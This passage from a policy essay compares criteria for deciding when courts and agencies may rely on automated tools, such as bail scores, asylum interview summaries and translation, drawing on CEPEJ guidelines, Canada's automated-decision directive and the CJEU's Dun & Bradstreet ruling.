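His argument is weaker as a case for removing the human. A tool's average accuracy does not show how it will handle a case like Yonas's, where the input is false and a single question could reveal the error. The trials measure how often defendants miss court or are arrested, not the value of having someone who can hear an explanation. A safeguard that matters in one case out of 200 would hardly affect their results.

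It is unclear why judges seem to depart from their tools more often than police and prison staff do. A plausible reason is that judges are more independent, since they do not work for the body that chose the software. A prison officer who overrides a rating may have to justify the override to the manager who introduced the tool. But incentives can still influence judges, as Kentucky's recommendation showed.

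Lack of time did not stop judges in the mid-Atlantic city from overriding recommendations. They usually decided before the hearing, on the basis of a written report, and the hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, yet they overrode nearly one recommendation in five. Lack of time may help explain why so many of those overrides were bad.

The interface may matter more. The report given to the mid-Atlantic judges listed the facts behind the score and information that the tool ignored, which gave them grounds to disagree with it. An official who sees only a coloured label has less to go on, and requiring a written paragraph to reject the label gives officials a reason to accept it.

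An agency can test how much a tool influences its staff by hiding the recommendation in a random half of cases. The Home Office could do this with IPIC, copying the Dane County design. If decisions matched the recommendation 95 per cent of the time when staff saw it and 70 per cent when they did not, the tool would have raised agreement by 25 percentage points. Independent reviewers could then read a sample from each half and judge whether the tool had made decisions better or only more alike.

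## Criteria proposed for placing the line

Governments can measure how much a tool influences staff by hiding its recommendations from half of them, but only once the tool is in use. Before that, they have to decide which tasks to give to software. Regulators, judges and scholars have proposed six criteria: how much is at stake for the person, how much discretion the task allows, whether a mistake can be undone, how much the output influences the result, how easily someone can check the output, and whether the person affected can contest it. Each is sensible but gives a poor answer for at least one tool that governments already use or plan to use.

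### The stakes for the person

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) is part of the Council of Europe, not the EU. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) call for "full human judicial intervention" when a case could deprive someone of their liberty, affects fundamental rights, or involves minors or people who lack legal capacity. In those cases generative AI may provide only technical support. The guidelines are practical advice to judges and justice authorities. Because they address only generative AI, they do not cover a bail score calculated from a points table.

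CEPEJ wants courts to introduce generative AI in phases, starting with tasks that do not directly affect a judge's decision.

| Phase | What the AI may do | What the court must do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | Nothing yet | Audit its readiness, train staff, set up an oversight committee |
| First | Extract names, dates and amounts, transcribe recordings after a hearing, help allocate cases, answer the public's procedural questions | Measure workload and user satisfaction |
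| Second | Write hearing minutes, index long files, help draft routine orders, identify the disputed issues | Compare work with and without the tool, look for bias in decisions |
| Third | Suggest case law, summarise judgments and filings, and finally propose drafts in highly standardised procedures | Evaluate the earlier phases, approve each new step, have a plan for going back |

All of these pilots would be limited to simple matters, such as payment orders, small claims and standard fines, in which all the evidence is in documents. In a CEPEJ survey of member states in October 2025, 46 per cent of the 33 that answered reported that their courts use generative AI. They most often mentioned summaries and editing, although CEPEJ leaves summaries of judgments and filings until the third phase.

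The rule on liberty would keep a drafting tool out of Yonas's bail hearing, but it might not prevent the error about his address. CEPEJ does not define technical support, and its first phase includes software that extracts key facts from documents and enters them in a template. A program that filled in "none" under "address" on his bail form would look like technical support. High stakes justify watching a case closely, but they don't show which step is dangerous.

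CEPEJ is also less consistent about liberty than the rule suggests. In a later passage, it calls for readable explanations of AI recommendations that affect liberty, and for systems that "promote alternatives to imprisonment". A tool that promotes such alternatives gives advice on the outcome, which goes well beyond technical support.

### The room for discretion

If the law allows only one right answer, having an official work it out by hand adds little. Canada uses this idea to decide which government software needs safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a department can't avoid it by having an officer sign the decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules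 apply even if the system only shows the officer a score or a summary. Such a rule would cover asylum interview summaries like those in Britain, whereas the European Commission would exempt "neutral" summaries from the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It covers administrative decisions, so it does not apply to judges' rulings. It also exempts systems that only apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. Software that sorts applications by the applicant's province is exempt, but the directive covers software that sorts them by complexity using criteria it developed itself.

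This boundary works badly when a legislature writes a prediction into the legal rule, as Louisiana did. A directive like Canada's would cover the TIGER program, because it produces a score about a person. But the step that kept Calvin Alexander from a parole hearing was a check on whether his rating was "low". That check applies a clear statutory rule, so it would probably be exempt. Because the legislature removed the parole board's discretion, this criterion no longer gives a reason to involve a person.

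The law gives Harris County's bail magistrates discretion, but they mostly decide by rule. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, Manchanda and colleagues could reproduce at least 85 per cent of decisions with a simple formula. They still don't want to replace the magistrates, because they argue that a person must be available when the formula is wrong, the circumstances are unusual or the data are false, and errors are common in criminal justice records. On this view, the need for a person depends more on how reliable the records are than on how much discretion the law grants.

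CEPEJ applies the criterion to legal questions. It would not entrust AI with cases that need a new interpretation of the law, because AI does not understand what is true. That reason may weaken as models improve. CEPEJ would also keep constitutional questions with human judges, because these concern how citizens have chosen to govern themselves. This second reason is more durable, and CEPEJ would apply it even if a model could answer such questions well.

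### Reversibility

An agency can let software make decisions whose errors can be corrected later, and save its officials' time for the rest. Canada's directive applies this idea through four impact levels. Decisions at Level I tend to have effects that are "reversible and brief", while those at Level IV tend to have effects that are "irreversible and perpetual". In the 2023 text, software may decide alone at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, people must take part at specific points and make the final decision. A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Canada amended the directive in June 2025, but it still requires more human involvement at higher impact levels. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the amendments strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

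Three nights in a cell are hard to place on this scale because they are brief but irreversible. Irreversibility seems a better reason than length for requiring a person to decide, since someone can lose their job over even a short detention.

The scoring creates a bigger problem. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the questionnaire that departments use to find a system's level. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and Level III, where a person must make the final decision, begins at 51 per cent. But the questions about the impact on people, which include reversibility, are worth only 52 points. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them would get 31 per cent from those questions, which is Level II. To reach Level III, it would need another 35 points for such things as its data and its algorithm. A simple tool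 that uses little data could fall short of that, even if people went to jail because of it.

Good safeguards can lower the level too. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for managing risks, 15 per cent comes off the system's risk score. A system with 90 points would drop from 53 to 45 per cent, and from Level III to Level II, where the directive does not require a human decision. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the right one, so a department that has not investigated a risk gets a lower score than one that has found it.

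### Influence on the result

In *Judge v Robot?* (2018), law professor Tania Sourdin examined how technology could support, supplement or replace the work of judges. A version with the same title for the Judicial Commission of New South Wales describes three levels of change. Supportive technology informs and advises people in the justice system. Replacement technology takes over activities that people used to do. Disruptive technology changes how judges work and allows very different processes. Sourdin expects the more serious ethical problems mainly at the second and third levels. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's proposed ban relies on a similar distinction between deciding and "supportive uses".

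The categories help describe how a court changes, but they are hard to use as a boundary because a tool often supports a person by replacing someone else's work or part of their own. Translation software supports the judge by replacing the interpreter. A case summary supports the caseworker by replacing her first reading of the file, when she would have noticed what the summary leaves out.

A government can also describe almost any tool as support. *When is a decision automated?* recounts how the Home Office defended a tool for sorting visa applications as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The department promised to review the tool and stopped using it in August 2020, before a court could hear a legal challenge to it. The full details of the algorithm are still unknown. Allocation can influence the result if officers handling one group of applications have less time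 for each, or expect more fraud.

Case allocation also matters in court. Manchanda and colleagues found that two of the Harris County magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Software that assigned the case of a 21-year-old like Daniel to one rather than the other could largely determine whether he went home. Yet CEPEJ puts help with allocating cases in its first phase, among tasks with no direct impact on decisions, and the European Commission treats allocation by workload as ancillary. Random allocation would at least prevent anyone from steering a case to a particular magistrate.

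Measuring a tool's influence on decisions would be better than inferring it from the type of task. The CJEU did something similar in the SCHUFA ruling when it looked at how a bank used credit scores in practice. But measuring influence requires a trial like Dane County's, and by then the tool is already affecting people.

### Outputs that never bind

CEPEJ tries to limit the influence of AI by protecting judges' freedom to ignore it. AI outputs "shall never be binding", judges never have to use them, and they can opt out of receiving suggestions. Judges do not have to justify departing from a recommendation. CEPEJ also asks developers not to make their models as persuasive as possible.

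Home Office caseworkers reportedly have to explain their decisions only when they reject the tool's recommendation, which would put pressure on them to agree with it. The rule on justification spares judges that pressure, but a court that never learns why its judges disagree with a tool can't tell good overrides from bad ones. Judges could instead give reasons in the same way for every decision, while the software records whether each decision matched the recommendation. The court would then learn why judges disagree without putting pressure on them to agree.

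Elsewhere in the guidelines, CEPEJ weakens this freedom by calling for procedural law to determine in advance when courts use AI, so that judges do not have to switch it on. A judge with a right to opt out would still see the AI's suggestion unless she used that right. Spain's rule protects her freedom better because software may draft a ruling only if the judge wants a draft, so she works without one by default.

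### Whether anyone can check the output

An AI system's mistake does little harm if the person who receives the output can find it. CEPEJ therefore requires judges to verify that a summary matches the original. It also wants systems to show the source of each statement and to check legal citations against official databases automatically. These features would help the British caseworkers, whose summaries contain no references to the transcript.

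CEPEJ recommends using only models whose internal process for reaching a result is visible. Read strictly, that would exclude the language models its guidelines are about, since nobody can yet fully trace how such a model produces a sentence. A more practical standard would require the output to be easy to compare with its source, however the model produced it.

Whether a judge can check an AI system's output is a less helpful criterion when the output is a prediction. A judge can check the facts behind a defendant's arrest score but cannot check in advance whether police will arrest the defendant again. The score can therefore pass every check the judge is able to make and still be wrong.

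### Contestability and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The affected person is often best placed to check a decision, but only if they know what the machine did. The leading European ruling on this is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman identified as CK a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit scoring company, had rated her creditworthiness too low.

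Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but refused to tell her more, citing trade secrecy. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although it had given her no further information. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

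According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses a person's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot bar access in every case where it would reveal a trade secret.

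An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed a more technical list. It included the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether its explanation was accurate. Even if she understood the explanation, she could not tell from it alone whether it was true. The CJEU's solution of showing protected material to a regulator or court would allow this check without publishing other people's data.

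Telling people how different data would have changed the result would work very well for a points table. Yonas's explanation could read: "You have 7 points. With a stable address you would have 5 and would not count as high risk." He would see the error at once. A summary is harder to explain this way, because nobody can list all the changes to an interview that would have produced a different summary. Applicants would learn more from seeing the summary next to the transcript.

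The ruling does not give Yonas a right to that sentence, because it interprets the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and bail and parole scores normally come under the Law Enforcement Directive. CEPEJ's guidelines go further in one respect by giving parties a right to know which parts of a ruling generative AI helped to produce.

A decision is contestable only if the person affected gets an explanation and someone has the power to change the outcome. Even if Louisiana told Alexander exactly how his rating came about, the parole board still could not disregard it.

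### What a real human review needs

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft by the Dutch data protection authority, quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Regulators have since described real involvement in more detail. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends assessing the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The most concrete list is the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wrote so that the EU institutions it oversees could assess themselves. Together with the evidence from courts and agencies, these sources point to five conditions.

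The reviewer needs authority to reach a different result from the system's. The European Data Protection Supervisor wants the reviewer's job description to include the power to override the system, and wants the reviewer to be able to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. Formal authority is not enough if a manager treats each override as a failure.

The reviewer also needs enough time, and an agency can calculate how much. In the Home Office trial, caseworkers without a summary took about 72 minutes to review an interview transcript. At that speed, a reviewer could finish fewer than six transcripts in a seven-hour day, even if she spent no time writing. If her target is 15 decisions a day, she cannot be reading the evidence in full. The EDPS suggests setting a maximum workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during reviews.

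A reviewer who sees only the tool's inputs will tend to repeat its mistakes, so she needs the underlying material. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the authority, in its July 2025 guidance, expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. In Yonas's case, the underlying material includes the recording of his police statement as well as the translation.

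The judge should give her own reasons. If she has to explain from the evidence why Yonas should stay in jail, she may notice how little of it supports the finding about his address. That benefit disappears if software writes the explanation and she signs it. She should give reasons whether or not she agrees with the tool, which is compatible with CEPEJ's rule that judges need not specifically justify departing from it.

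Finally, the agency should record which tool it used, what the output was, when the reviewer saw it and what she did next. Without this record, a detainee can't show that nobody considered his case. The EDPS recommends recording every override and auditing a sample of decisions, for example one in ten. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed that departments document overrides and, when they refuse someone a benefit, explain how officers used the system's output.

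An agency can meet all five conditions and still have reviewers who miss errors, so it should test them. The EDPS suggests inserting known faults into the work, where this can't harm anyone, and having staff decide some cases without the system. If a manager gives a caseworker 20 old summaries, each missing one important fact, and she finds three, the agency learns that her review catches few omissions. The EDPS also lists how often reviewers override the system as a possible performance measure. Making this a target could do harm, since good and bad reviewers can override equally often.

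The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that human oversight is no "silver bullet", and that an agency should not deploy a system that needs frequent correction to work properly.

### Five tools compared

The table applies the six criteria to the kinds of tools described in earlier sections. The bail score is assumed to come from a public points table, like the PSA, and the parole score is assumed to work like Louisiana's.

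| Criterion | Judgment translation | Asylum interview translation | Case summary | Advisory bail score | Binding parole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually low, as the judges have already decided | Very high | As high as in the case itself | High | High |
| Discretion | Little | Little | Some, in choosing what matters | None in adding the points, much in the bail decision | None left to the board |
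| Reversibility | A corrected version usually suffices | An appeal may help, but perhaps not after removal | An appeal may help, if someone finds the error | Days in jail are lost | Months or years in prison are lost |
| Influence | None on that ruling | Can decide whether officials believe the applicant | Hard to measure | Modest in Dane County | Decisive when it rules out parole |
| Checking | Easy for a bilingual reader | Hard without a recording and a speaker of the language | Easy for inventions, hard for omissions | Easy for the facts, impossible for the forecast | Possible for the facts, impossible for the forecast |
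| Contestability | Good, as both texts are available | Good only if the applicant can check the translation | Poor if nobody discloses it | Good if the defendant sees the points | Poor, as the board cannot disregard the rating |

The criteria all support using AI to translate court judgments, as long as people check the result. They conflict most over translating asylum interviews. A translator has little discretion over what the applicant said, which favors using software, but the high stakes and the difficulty of checking are reasons not to. Those two criteria are the better guide here, because the danger comes from an error that the official can't see.

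A public advisory bail score is easier to check and contest than a secret case summary. A defendant's lawyer can recalculate the score and argue about each point, whereas an asylum seeker may never learn that a summary of her interview exists. Most rules nevertheless treat summaries as harmless support and scores as a threat to the judge's independence, and scores do come closer to the decision.

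The binding parole score does badly on every criterion except discretion, where it does well only because the statute left none. Adding the criteria together, as Canada's questionnaire does, is therefore dangerous, because good marks on some can outweigh a very bad mark on another. Even if the parole score had excellent data, full documentation and well-trained staff behind it, Alexander would still be in prison without a hearing. Treating some criteria as minimum conditions would be safer. Where liberty is at stake, the tool's output should never be binding, and someone with the power to change the result should be able to compare the output with the original evidence. The other criteria can then determine how much further protection a tool needs.

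High stakes can also be a reason to use AI. If a detained asylum seeker speaks a rare language and no interpreter is available for three weeks, refusing machine translation means she spends those weeks in detention. One possible criterion is whom the result would favour, a distinction Oriol Mir draws in a volume edited by Hofmann and Pflücke (2024). An official could rely on the machine translation to release her at once, but would have to wait for an interpreter before using it to disbelieve her. This criterion works less well when a result that favours one person endangers another. If Spanish police relied on a low VioGén risk rating to reduce a woman's protection, the result would favour the man who had attacked her.
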